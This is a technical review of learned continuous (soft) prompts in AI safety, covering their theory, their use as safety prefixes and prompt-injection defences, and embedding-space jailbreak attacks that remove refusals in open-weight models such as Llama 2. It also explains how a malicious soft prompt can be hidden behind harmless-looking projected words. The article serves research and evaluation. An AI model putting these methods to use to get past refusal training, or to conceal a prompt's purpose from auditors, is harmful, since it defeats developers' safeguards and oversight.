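# Learned continuous prompts in AI safety: their use as a defence and as an attack

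## What a learned continuous prompt is

A learned continuous prompt, or soft prompt, is a short sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) given to a language model along with ordinary text to change how it responds. Gradient descent, the step-by-step error correction used to train the model itself, finds the vectors while the model's weights stay fixed. Researchers at Google and Stanford introduced the technique in 2021 to adapt large models with fewer resources than retraining requires. Safety researchers later used it both to make models refuse harmful requests more reliably and to make them stop refusing. Both uses are relevant to how fragile refusals are and to the risks of models whose weights anyone can download.

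### From text to vectors

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Vocabulary size varies between models. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists 32,000 entries for Llama 2, a model family from 2023, about 152,000 for the larger Qwen2.5 models and 201,088 for gpt-oss. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives 262,000.

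Each token has an embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input. The embeddings form a table with one row per token. For the 8-billion-weight model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the table has 128,000 rows of 4,096 numbers. The rows for a sentence's tokens, in order, form the input to the model's first layer. Every layer then computes new vectors, called activations, for each position, using that position and the ones before it. From the final activation at the last position, the model computes a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

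The model does not check that its input vectors are rows of the embedding table. Its first layer multiplies and adds whatever numbers it receives. The 128,000 embeddings are scattered points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and almost all of that space matches no token. Models that handle sound and images depend on accepting such vectors in normal use. The 12-billion-weight Gemma 4 model, for instance, takes audio in 40-millisecond chunks and projects each chunk directly into the embedding space.

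A soft prompt can work even when its vectors are far from any used in the model's training. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, trained soft prompts as a defence and measured the size of their vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B, the absolute values of the 4,096 numbers in an ordinary token's vector add up to 34 on average, compared with 4,332 for the learned vectors. With five of these learned vectors in front of its input, the model still followed ordinary instructions about as well as before. It beat a reference model in 28.5% of comparisons, compared with 29.1% without them.

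### Prompt tuning

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, gave the method its name and its simplest form. Write x for the input text, E(x) for its embeddings and y for the wanted output. The soft prompt P is a matrix with one row per learned vector, each row as long as a token's embedding, and [P; E(x)] means the rows of P followed by the rows of E(x). Prompt tuning then solves this problem, averaged over a set of training pairs (x, y):

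minimise over P: −log p(y | [P; E(x)])

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the whole of y, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. The negative logarithm is zero when the model is certain to produce y and grows without limit as p approaches zero. At each training step, the software runs the model on some pairs, computes this loss, and works backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each number in P would alter it. It then shifts P slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This calculation uses the model's weights but doesn't change them. Someone training a prompt therefore needs access to the weights, while someone using the finished prompt needs only a way to insert vectors into the model.

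Before training, P can be set to random numbers or to the embeddings of real words. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026), which uses soft prompts in reinforcement learning, describes starting from a written prompt. In the experiments by Lester and colleagues, the choice of starting values mattered a lot for small models and not at all for the largest. Li, Su and Collier (2025), in *A Survey on Prompt Tuning*, list sensitivity to the starting values among the method's known weaknesses, along with slow convergence and a dependence on the learning rate.

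Lester and colleagues tested prompt tuning on T5, a family of Google models, using SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. On small models, prompt tuning performed much worse than retraining all the weights. The gap narrowed as the models grew and had closed at 11 billion weights. At that size, even a single learned vector gave strong results.

A soft prompt is tiny compared with the model it is used on. Five vectors of 4,096 numbers contain 20,480 numbers, which take up about 41 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. The weights of an 8-billion-weight model take up about 16 gigabytes at the same precision, roughly 390,000 times as much. Chen and colleagues used a soft prompt of this length on their Llama models, and training it took one hour on four data-centre graphics processors. Training is the computationally demanding part because the error has to travel back through the whole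 model.

### Neighbouring techniques

Several other methods also change a model's behaviour without building a new model, and the safety literature often compares them with soft prompts.

| Technique | What changes | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | A few learned vectors | The input only |
| Prefix tuning | Learned vectors at a few extra positions | Every layer |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, all or some of them | The whole model |
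| Activation steering | Activations, usually by adding a fixed vector | Chosen inner layers, while the model runs |
| Optimised text prompt | The choice of real tokens | The input only |

Prefix tuning is slightly older than prompt tuning. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, used it to make GPT-2 write descriptions of data tables. They trained about 0.1% as many numbers as the model has weights and roughly matched fine-tuning. They also tried learned vectors at the input alone, which is essentially prompt tuning, and this did much worse. On a set of restaurant descriptions, the full prefix scored 69.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written text, while the best input-only version scored 62.2. They concluded that tuning the embedding layer alone is not expressive enough.

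Model size probably explains much of the apparent contradiction between this result and that of Lester and colleagues. The GPT-2 model had 345 million weights, and prompt tuning was weak on small T5 models too. The tasks also differed, and a prompt has more to control when a model writes a paragraph than when it chooses a label. Prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE at 11 billion weights, and current chat models fall on both sides of that size. The Gemma 4 family runs from 2.3 billion to 31 billion. Results on language-understanding tasks also don't establish how a short prompt can change a model's behaviour.

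Li and Liang rank text prompts lowest in expressive power, then learned input vectors, then prefix tuning. The first step of this ranking follows from the definitions, because any text prompt is also a soft prompt whose rows come from the embedding table. The best soft prompt of a given length therefore can't have a higher training loss than the best text prompt of that length. It is also easier to find, because gradient descent can change a vector by a small amount, whereas a search over text must switch between whole tokens. Text prompts have the advantage that anyone can type them into a chat window.

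Soft prompts differ from activation steering in the same way that Lester and colleagues distinguished prompt tuning from adapters, which are small trainable layers inserted into a fixed model. Adapters rewrite activations directly, whereas prompt tuning leaves the model's function unchanged and adds learned vectors to its input. Those vectors influence later positions only through the model's own attention, which limits what prompt tuning can achieve.

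### Reading a soft prompt back as words

One way to find out what a soft prompt does is to turn it into text. Nearest-token projection does this by replacing each vector with the vocabulary token whose embedding is closest to it. Lester and colleagues found that the tokens nearest to a learned vector could form a cluster of closely related words, such as "technology", "technologies" and "technological", but the words made little sense when read in sequence.

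Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the words a continuous prompt projects to can also be misleading. They added a penalty to the prompt-tuning objective for distance from the embeddings of a chosen text. They trained prompts for five classification tasks on GPT-2 Large, each time with one of 62 irrelevant texts as the target. In most cases the prompt projected almost word for word to the chosen text and lost less than 2% of its accuracy. A prompt for classifying film reviews as positive or negative could project to instructions for another task or to computer code. This was easier to achieve with larger models.

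An inspector who projects a downloaded soft prompt onto the vocabulary learns little about its purpose, and Khashabi and colleagues warned that an attacker could hide a malicious prompt behind harmless words. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) instead have the model generate a description from its internal representations of the prompt. The descriptions were often accurate, more so for prompts that performed their task well. This helps with auditing, but because the descriptions aren't always accurate, they are a weak guarantee against someone who is trying to conceal a prompt's purpose.

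### Refusals, and how researchers score attacks on them

After its first round of training, a model continues any text, harmful or not. In refusal training, developers then train it further on harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for declining such requests, until a refusal becomes the likely continuation. They say little about the details. For example, Google DeepMind lists the content that Gemma 4 should not produce, such as hate speech and instructions for dangerous activities, and mentions "train-time mitigations" without describing them.

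Refusal training adjusts the same weights that produce every other answer, and it lowers the probability of other continuations without making them impossible. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. With one reply per request, none succeeded. With 100 replies per request, at the default randomness setting of a popular program for running models, a judge model found at least one success for half of the requests, and a rough manual check put the share at 42%. They hypothesise that refusal training suppresses harmful answers without excluding them. The model is small and dates from 2023, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems.

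A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. In prompt injection, the user is honest, and the hostile instructions are in data that the model processes for them, such as a web page or an email. A model can resist one and not the other, because an injected instruction, such as one to forward a file, need not involve anything harmful in itself.

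For both, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack gets the behaviour it seeks. Many papers count a request as a success if any of several replies shows that behaviour, so allowing more tries raises the rate. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% chance of success on each independent try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries.

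The cheapest way to judge whether an attack succeeded is to search each reply for stock refusal phrases and count every reply without one as a success. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) checks about 215,000 replies against a list of 30 such phrases, at no cost and with the same result every time. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) describes two errors this method makes: it counts a harmful answer containing "Sorry" as a refusal, and it counts nonsense as a success if it contains no apology.

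The main alternative to keyword matching is a judge model, a second language model that receives the request, the reply and written criteria, such as whether the reply refuses and how specific and convincing it is. The two methods disagree because keyword matching only checks that refusal phrases are absent, while a judge model is meant to detect a usable answer. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, translating requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, scored highest of eight attacks by keywords (96.0%) and lowest by a judge model (2.7%). Of the 50 replies they examined, 31 had only translated the request back into English.

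Automated judges also misclassify replies. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them with human labels. The best, JADES, matched the human labels on 92.3% of 400 replies and counted 5.8% of the failed jailbreaks as successes. On a second set, which left out explicit refusals and so kept the harder cases, more than a third of the replies that the JailbreakBench judge counted as jailbreaks were failures according to the human labels. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) shows how such errors distort the measured success rate. With a false-positive rate of 5.8%, an attack that never worked would still appear to succeed about 6% of the time. If the judge errs more often on one model's replies than on another's, even the ranking of the two models can be wrong. A small difference between two success rates therefore means little unless the same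 well-tested judge produced both. A keyword score near 100% shows only that refusals disappeared, and the replies may still not contain harmful answers.

### Defence and attack as the same calculation

A safety prefix is a soft prompt trained to make a model behave more safely. A defender can train one with the prompt-tuning objective unchanged, using harmful requests as the inputs x and refusals as the target outputs y. To defend against prompt injection, Chen and colleagues use documents with planted instructions as x, and the undefended model's answers to the same documents without those instructions as y.

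An embedding-space attack optimises input vectors directly to get a forbidden answer. Schwinn and colleagues minimise the cross-entropy between the model's output and a target reply, freezing the weights and changing only the added vectors. For a fixed target, cross-entropy is the target's negative log-probability (possibly divided by its length), so the objective is the same as before. Their vectors follow the request instead of preceding it, which changes only the order inside the brackets. Optimising for a single request x gives an individual attack, while averaging the loss over many requests gives a universal attack, which may also work on requests outside the training set.

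The two uses differ in y, which is a refusal for the defence and compliance for the attack. The defender must also avoid over-refusal, the refusing of harmless requests, which could result from training a prompt only on refusals. Chen and colleagues face a similar risk of spoiling ordinary answers, so they leave half of their training examples free of any attack. This precaution adds more pairs of x and y but no new term to the objective.

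## Theory: what a short learned prompt can make a fixed model do

A soft prompt, whether used for defence or attack, can change a model's output only through a few learned vectors. Some theorems show that such vectors cannot alter certain computations in a fixed model, while others show that the right vectors can make some fixed models produce almost any behaviour. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the model's weights.

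### One attention head

Attention is the step in which a language model combines information from different positions in its input. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. For the position it is updating, a head computes a score s for every token available to it, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

w_j = exp(s_j) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(s) over all the tokens

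The head also computes another vector, called a value, for each token. Its output o is the average of these values, weighted by w.

Now put one learned vector in front of the text, with score s₀ and value v₀. Its share of the attention is a = exp(s₀) / (exp(s₀) + Z). The numerators for the original tokens stay the same but their common denominator grows, which multiplies each of their weights by 1 − a. The output becomes:

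new output = (1 − a) × o + a × v₀

The ratio between the weights of two original tokens is exp(s_j − s_k), which doesn't depend on the learned vector's score, s₀. Suppose two tokens have scores of 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 2.718 and 1, so their weights are 0.731 and 0.269. A learned vector with a score of 3 adds 20.086 to the sum of the exponentials and gets 0.844 of the attention. The tokens' weights fall to 0.114 and 0.042, but the first weight is still 2.72 times the second.

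*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) had already described prefix tuning as a mixture of this kind. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) worked out what this implies about the method's power. A learned vector can pull a head's output towards a fixed point, and the text affects only how strong the pull is. Fine-tuning is more flexible because it changes the matrices that produce the scores, so it can change which token gets the most attention. With n learned vectors, v₀ becomes a weighted average of their values, and the prompt can pull in up to n directions. The prefixes that Petrov and colleagues trained left most of this freedom unused, because attention was divided among the learned vectors in nearly the same way whatever the input.

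### Why later layers loosen the limit

The fixed ratio holds within one layer for given inputs. The first layer's outputs feed the second, so a prompt that shifts those outputs also shifts the second layer's scores. Petrov and colleagues show this for two attention layers with nothing between them. Here t_i is the first layer's original output at position i, μ is the value of the learned vector, and H is the fixed matrix from which the second layer computes its scores. Without the prompt, position i's score for token j is t_i·H t_j.

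The calculation is simplest if the learned vector gets the same share a at every position. Each t then becomes (1 − a)t + aμ. Multiplying out gives four terms, two of which are the same for every token j and cancel in the softmax. The other two are:

(1 − a)² t_i·H t_j + a(1 − a) μ·H t_j

The first term is the old score, scaled down. The second depends on both the learned vector and the token, so it can change how the tokens rank. For example, with a = 0.5, old scores of 1 and 0, and values of 0 and 4 for μ·H t_j, the new scores are 0.25 and 1. The split of attention between the two tokens changes from 73/27 to 32/68.

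Some of the limit remains, because the added term raises or lowers a token's score by the same amount for every position i, whereas fine-tuning can change H and so rewrite the rule for which positions attend to which tokens. Real models also have other computations between attention layers, and the effects become harder to analyse with each layer. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes significantly changed the attention patterns of full language models, and that longer prefixes changed them more. Part of that change may be the share a, which the one-head formula allows. Still, the prefixes performed badly even when the patterns changed, which is a reason to doubt that fixed attention patterns explain prefix tuning's weak results.

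A soft prompt's position also affects what information it can use. At the start of the input, it can't draw on the text after it, so the activations at its own positions are the same for every request. In the embedding-space attack by Schwinn and colleagues, the learned vectors follow the request, so they can take in information from it in the first layer and pass that on in later layers. Petrov and colleagues note that their results don't necessarily cover this case, and leave open whether a soft prompt is more powerful at the end of the input.

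### Selecting a skill or learning a new one

Petrov and colleagues tested the practical effect of these limits on small transformers. They trained a model with one layer and one head to sort ten digits into ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. After they fine-tuned all its weights, it sorted in descending order with 85% accuracy. When they instead trained a one-vector prefix for the descending task, accuracy was 0%. The model's head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix couldn't reverse that.

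Petrov and colleagues then trained a model on a mixture of four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. Nothing in the input indicated which task was wanted, so the model chose more or less at random and scored 22% to 25% on each. A prefix trained for one task raised accuracy on it to between 90% and 98%. They think that the attention heads prepare the solutions to all four tasks in parallel, and that the prefix's fixed pull selects one. In their plots, the activations were unrelated to the coming answer without a prefix and formed separate clusters with one.

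A prefix could also combine skills. In a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks, a prefix of ten vectors per layer reached 93% accuracy on sorting and then adding one, a task the model had never seen. On another new task, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs, accuracy was 1%. The number of trainable values doesn't explain this failure. In a four-layer model, LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds small, structured changes to the weights, reached 92% on the counting task, while a prefix with the same number of trainable values scored 0%.

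Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a related conclusion from probability theory. They treat a trained network as a predictor that assigns probabilities to the tasks in its training data and updates them as it processes its input. A prompt acts as evidence about which task the input comes from. It can make the predictor optimal for some target tasks, but optimal prediction on others requires changing the network's weights.

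Switching between refusing and answering looks more like selecting a task than learning one, because a chat model already produces both kinds of reply. If so, short soft prompts should be well suited to both strengthening and removing refusals. Petrov and colleagues go further and argue that prompts can't steer a model towards new adversarial behaviour, so successful jailbreaks indicate that alignment training masks undesirable skills instead of removing them. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the attention formula alone, and the supporting experiments use toy models. Petrov and colleagues say it is unclear how far the limits apply to large language models.

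### Models in which a prompt can do almost anything

Petrov and colleagues also present a result in the same paper that seems to contradict its main message. They design a transformer in which a single learned vector can produce any reply up to a given length. The vector has one number for each position in the reply. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, the reply made of tokens 4, 9 and 1 becomes the vector (0.3, 0.8, 0). One attention head reads the vector, another reads the current position, and the rest of the network picks out the matching number and converts it to a token. A second construction stores a whole table of one-token answers to one-token inputs in the same way. In both constructions, the model only looks up content that is stored in the vector.

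Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) extend the idea to continuous functions in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*. They divide the possible inputs and outputs into a grid, so that there are only finitely many functions from inputs to outputs, and build a transformer that contains all of them. The prompt selects one. The number of functions grows extremely fast as the grid becomes finer. Even if the input and output each consist of two numbers with two possible values apiece, there are 4 inputs, 4 outputs and 4⁴ = 256 functions. A finer grid gives a closer approximation but needs a deeper model.

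Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, do without the catalogue. They show that a single head can approximate any continuous function f whose inputs x are vectors of length 1. Each vector in the prefix stores a sample point p_k and the function's value there, and the head computes:

f(x) ≈ Σ exp(λ x·p_k) f(p_k) / Σ exp(λ x·p_k)

This is a weighted average in which the samples nearest to x count most. A larger λ concentrates the weight on fewer samples, and adding samples makes the fit closer. The construction needs T + 2 layers to handle sequences of T inputs, regardless of the precision required.

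The one-head formula still holds here. The specially chosen weights keep the original tokens from attending to one another, which brings the prompt's share a close to 1. The input then determines how the attention divides among the many prompt vectors, so the point towards which they move the output can vary with x. Petrov (2025) resolves the apparent contradiction in his doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation*, by explaining that the prompt never has to change the attention among the original tokens.

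The prefix may have to be extremely long. In the 2024 paper, the bound on its length is proportional to ε^−(10 + 14m + 4m²), where ε is the allowed error and m is the dimension of the sphere on which the inputs lie. The theorem starts at m = 8, where the exponent is −378, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 2³⁷⁸, or more than 10¹¹³. A better proof might lower the bound. Petrov and colleagues also say that training on real data is unlikely to produce the weights they assume, and that it remains an open question which functions a prefix can approximate in a real trained model.

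Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that a single finite-size transformer can compute any computable function given the right prompt, though that transformer is still a special one. In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) use a single attention layer with random, untrained weights. They calculate soft prompts that make it approximate any function from a broad class of continuous functions, with a trade-off between the size of the prompt's vectors, their number and the width of the layer. Because the layer is untrained, everything specific to the function comes from the prompt.

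These constructions also suggest why learned vectors tend to be large. In the 2024 construction, λ becomes part of the prompt vectors, so a function that changes sharply between nearby inputs needs larger vectors. Wang and colleagues found that the size of a soft prompt for LLaMA 7B kept growing during training until the loss levelled off. The vectors that Chen and colleagues trained against prompt injection were more than a hundred times larger than those of ordinary tokens, which fits this pattern.

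### Limits for a given model

A universality theorem shows that a suitable model exists, but a defender or attacker has to work with a particular one. For a single-layer transformer under mild conditions, Wang and colleagues construct two training examples that no soft prompt of any length can fit. Both examples end in the same token, so at that position the head computes the same scores for the prompt in both cases, and the prompt moves both outputs towards the same point. The target outputs are chosen so that fitting them would require moving the outputs towards different points. In their experiments, the error stopped falling once the prompt reached a certain length, while LoRA brought it almost to zero. They also construct sets of n examples that need at least n prompt vectors to fit. Extending the two-example result to several layers is still an open problem.

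Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, prove that the number of arbitrary question–answer pairs a prompt can store grows at most in proportion to its length. The result holds for any fixed transformer of any depth, provided that its input vectors have a maximum size. Two nearly identical prompts produce nearly identical outputs, so a prompt of a given length has only a finite number of versions that differ noticeably in effect. That number grows exponentially with the length of the prompt, while the number of possible answer lists grows exponentially with the number of questions. Once there are too many questions for the prompt's length, almost all answer lists are out of reach. The number of pairs a prompt can store also has a fixed maximum, however long the prompt is.

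Meyer and colleagues criticise earlier universality proofs for relying on artificial models. They calculate that one such construction would need a prompt length of more than 10 to the power 10⁶⁴⁰ to memorise two short examples. The limit in their own theorem applies to arbitrary answers, but giving much the same refusal to every harmful request takes very little stored information. The limit therefore does not prevent a short safety prefix, or a short prompt that removes refusals, from working.

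### How much text one vector can hold

Each vector can still hold a lot of text when total capacity grows in proportion to the number of vectors. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) measured this capacity by training vectors for one text at a time until a language model could reproduce the text from them. This is prompt tuning with the text as the target output y and no input x. The longest text recovered from a single vector had 1,568 tokens, roughly the length of a short article. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. For Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, 16 vectors were enough for 7,168 tokens, or 448 per vector.

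A rough count of bits makes this less surprising. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes 17 bits, so 448 tokens take about 7,600 bits even if the model can't predict any of them. A vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each has 32,768 bits. Real text takes fewer bits because the model can predict much of it.

Petrov and colleagues compared a learned vector with a single real token as the prompt for LLaMA-7B. They tried each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary as the whole prompt and got 24,426 different continuations. When they varied one learned vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token continuations, and their search was not exhaustive.

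### Why the nearest words can mislead

Nearest-token projection discards almost all of this information. It keeps at most 17 bits per vector, so a vector that encodes an entire article projects to a single token. A vector projects to whichever token embedding is nearest, even if that embedding is very far away. The model's response depends on the vector's exact position, so two vectors that project to the same token can produce different responses.

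Khashabi and colleagues generalise from their experiments with irrelevant target texts. They hypothesise that, for any model, task and prompt length, there is a small margin Δ such that every text of that length has a soft prompt that projects to it and has a task loss within Δ of the best possible. They point out that training from different random starting values produces different good soft prompts, so there may be one that also meets a condition on its nearest words. The hypothesis has experimental support but no proof, and five classification tasks on one model can't establish a claim about every model and task.

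### Revealing information or supplying it

When a model with a soft prompt produces some text, the information in that text may come from the model's weights, in which case the prompt reveals something about the model, or from the prompt itself, as in the lookup-table construction. Prompt tuning can produce either kind of prompt, because it optimises the vectors only to make the target output likely.

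The difference matters most for individual attacks. A target reply of a sentence or two is far shorter than the 1,568 tokens that one vector has held. If an attacker trains vectors until the model produces that reply, the reply is weak evidence that the model's weights already contained the information, or even that the model tended to comply. Accurate detail that the model adds beyond the target is stronger evidence, because the attacker did not train for it.

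Success on unseen requests is stronger evidence that the content of the answers comes from the model. The prompt is finished before those requests arrive, so it can't contain answers tailored to them unless they overlap with the training examples. It may still supply a general habit, such as agreeing to help, but the model has to supply the specific content. Universal attacks that work on unseen requests provide this stronger evidence. The same reasoning applies when a soft prompt recovers facts that developers tried to make a model forget.

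*Probing via Prompting* (2022), which tested what linguistic information GPT-2 contains, also trained its prefix on a GPT-2 with random weights as a control. That prefix did much better than chance but barely better than always guessing the most common label, which it had apparently learned from the training data. The control measures how much a prompt can supply without help from a trained model. Hsu and Lai's theorem shows that a prompt can in principle supply a great deal even to a random network, so a low score on this control applies only to prompts of the same length trained by the same method.

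## Experiments that use learned prompts to break refusals

In all the attacks in this section, the attacker has downloaded an open-weight model and runs it on their own hardware, so they can compute gradients and feed the model any input vectors. They leave the weights unchanged. They minimise the prompt-tuning loss with an agreeable reply as the target, because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. The experiments differ in which vectors they change, how many requests one set of vectors must work for, and how they score success. Reported success rates for much the same attack range from 17% to 100%, depending on how success is scored.

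### The first attacks on input vectors

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) identified embedding-space attacks as a threat when most jailbreak research dealt with text. Researchers wanted attacks that would also work on closed models such as ChatGPT, which usually accept only text. Vectors optimised for one model don't transfer directly to another, because each model has its own embedding space. But a downloaded model is enough for much misuse, such as writing malicious software, spreading misinformation or running fake social media accounts.

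On the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2, the attack produced the agreeable opening for every request in AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. It took an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes through the model. The 100% "trigger response rate" measures only how replies began, not whether they went on to give a harmful answer. In some cases the model drifted away from the task and repeated one phrase.

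### One prompt per request, or one for all

*Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn et al., 2024) extended the experiment to four models with about 7 billion weights each. Two of them, Llama 2 and Vicuna, are chat models. The other two reveal little about how well refusal training holds up, because the Mistral model was the base version, without chat training, and LlamaGuard is a classifier that labels conversations as safe or unsafe.

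The team ran individual and universal attacks, using soft prompts of 1, 5 or 20 vectors. To see whether the universal prompts worked on unseen requests, it trained them on half or a quarter of AdvBench and tested them on the rest.

The team collected replies at intervals during optimisation and searched them for refusal phrases. The cumulative score counts a request as a success if any of its replies contains none. The other score uses one reply per request. For an individual attack, this is the reply from when the target opening first appeared. For a universal attack, it is the reply to the final version of the prompt. The team trained the universal prompts on a quarter of the requests. The ranges below cover the three prompt lengths.

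| Model | Individual, any reply | Individual, one reply | Universal on unseen requests, any reply | Universal on unseen requests, one reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 89.4–100% | 53.8–68.5% | 98.5–100% | 66.9–89.7% |
| Vicuna | 97.9–99.4% | 93.3–93.7% | 97.7–97.9% | 83.8–85.9% |
| Mistral (base) | 99.4–100% | 93.1–98.1% | 97.7–97.9% | 97.7% |
| LlamaGuard | 100% | 94.6–96.0% | 99.5–100% | 97.4–98.2% |

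Most cumulative scores, which count an attack as successful if any attempt during optimisation succeeds, are close to 100%. For individual attacks on Llama 2 with 20 vectors, cumulative scoring raises the success rate from 68.5% to 100%. Shorter prompts reach 89.4% with one vector and 96.7% with five.

A universal prompt trained on 130 requests stopped Llama 2 from refusing most of the other 390. Its training targets were reply openings that agreed to the request but contained no harmful instructions, so any specific harmful detail in the replies came from the model's weights.

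The cumulative score for universal attacks counts a request as broken if any of the prompts produced during optimisation succeeds on it, so a score of 99% doesn't mean that a single prompt works on 99% of requests. The final prompts were also less successful than earlier ones. With five vectors, training on half of the requests gave a final prompt that worked on 67.3% of unseen requests for Llama 2, compared with 89.0% after training on a quarter. Schwinn and colleagues suspect that the smaller training set helped because it meant fewer optimisation steps. This looks like overfitting, in which the vectors fit the target openings at the expense of what follows.

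According to the appendix, the scored text is what the model generates after the request, the learned vectors and the target. If the team inserted the target instead of waiting for the model to write it, the model had an agreeable opening to continue from, and the vectors may be only partly responsible for the result.

### Checks on the replies

Keyword matching may also have understated success. Schwinn and colleagues list 12 requests that Mistral never answered under attack. These make up 2.3% of AdvBench, which is consistent with the model's score of 97.7% for universal attacks trained on the full set. Eleven of the requests mention illegal drugs and the other is about evading taxes legally, so all 12 contain the letters "legal". If the list of refusal phrases included "illegal" or "legal", an answer that repeated the wording of the request would have counted as a refusal, so some or all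 of the 12 failures may be scoring errors.

The team also measured perplexity, which is low when a language model can predict a text well and usually high for garbled text. Replies under attack had lower perplexity than ordinary replies on all four models, so they were probably not random gibberish. They could still have been repetitive, because a phrase repeated many times is also easy to predict, and the 2023 experiments had produced such replies.

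A third check used toxic-bert, a classifier that scores text for toxic language. Scores rose significantly under attack for Llama 2, Mistral and LlamaGuard, but not for Vicuna (p = 0.73), even though nearly all attacks on Vicuna succeeded by the keyword measure. The classifier mainly detects explicit language, so calmly worded instructions for a crime could score low. On Llama 2, prompts with a lower loss led to more toxic replies, which suggests that the training objective is related to harmful output as well as to the absence of refusals.

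None of these checks measures whether an answer is correct. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine whether training for agreement makes a model invent more, and add that jailbreak evaluations commonly don't test correctness. They also report that the attack took less computation than removing refusals by fine-tuning and could recover facts from models trained to forget them.

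### Changing the request's own vectors

In *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) adjust the embeddings of the request's own tokens instead of adding vectors, using a loss that penalises moving far from the original values. They think earlier researchers avoided this for fear of destroying the request's meaning. The changes were so small that every vector's nearest token was still the original one, for all requests and models tested, so inspecting the input by nearest-token projection would show the original request word for word.

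This is an individual attack, optimised separately for each request. Li and colleagues tested it on four chat models with all 520 AdvBench requests and 320 from HarmBench, another public set. They compared it with three other attacks: the 2024 soft-prompt attack; nanoGCG, which uses gradients to search for a text suffix; and BEAST, which searches for a suffix without computing gradients for candidate tokens. A reply counted as a success only if two judge models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both classified it as harmful. The table compares the two embedding-space attacks on AdvBench.

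| Model | Request's own vectors, keywords | Request's own vectors, judges | Added soft prompt, keywords | Added soft prompt, judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 70.6% | 78.7% | 69.8% | 46.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.6% | 71.7% | 40.6% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 38.7% | 72.7% | 18.9% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.3% | 75.6% | 82.7% | 18.1% |

According to the judges, the two text attacks succeeded less often on AdvBench, with rates of 8.5% to 37.5% for nanoGCG and 4.6% to 24.6% for BEAST. On HarmBench, the success rates were 37.5% to 50.0% for the new attack, 16.9% to 39.4% for the soft prompt, 6.9% to 26.3% for nanoGCG and 8.1% to 43.8% for BEAST. The new attack had the highest success rate for every model on both sets, even when Li and colleagues used either judge alone.

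However, the new attack had up to four optimisation runs per request, with another run whenever keyword matching indicated a refusal, while each competing attack had one. After its first run, its keyword score was lower than the soft prompt's on three of the four models, on both request sets. Li and colleagues report the results after each run only by keyword score, so it is unclear how the judges would have ranked the attacks after one run each. The results show that small changes to a request's own vectors can break refusals, but not that this works better than adding vectors when both methods get the same number of runs.

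Success also depended heavily on the requests. The new attack failed on all four models for 36.2% of HarmBench requests, compared with 4.6% of AdvBench requests. Testing only on AdvBench would therefore make refusals look more fragile than testing on HarmBench.

### How far the scorer changes the result

The keyword score can be higher or lower than the judges' score. On Llama 3.2, the soft prompt removed refusal phrases from 82.7% of replies, but the judges rated only 18.1% harmful. On Qwen3, the new attack had a keyword score of 38.7% and a judges' score of 72.7%.

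Across all models and both request sets, 32.7% of the soft prompt's replies passed the keyword check but were safe according to both judges. Another 14.6% failed the check but were harmful according to both. For the new attack, the figures were 19.0% and 21.8%. When Li and colleagues read examples of the safe replies that had passed, they found unrelated harmless content, endless repetition, refusals in other languages and fiction in place of the requested material. The harmful replies that failed often included a warning or a word such as "illegal". Because the errors are large in both directions, no fixed correction can turn the 2024 keyword scores into rates of harmful answers.

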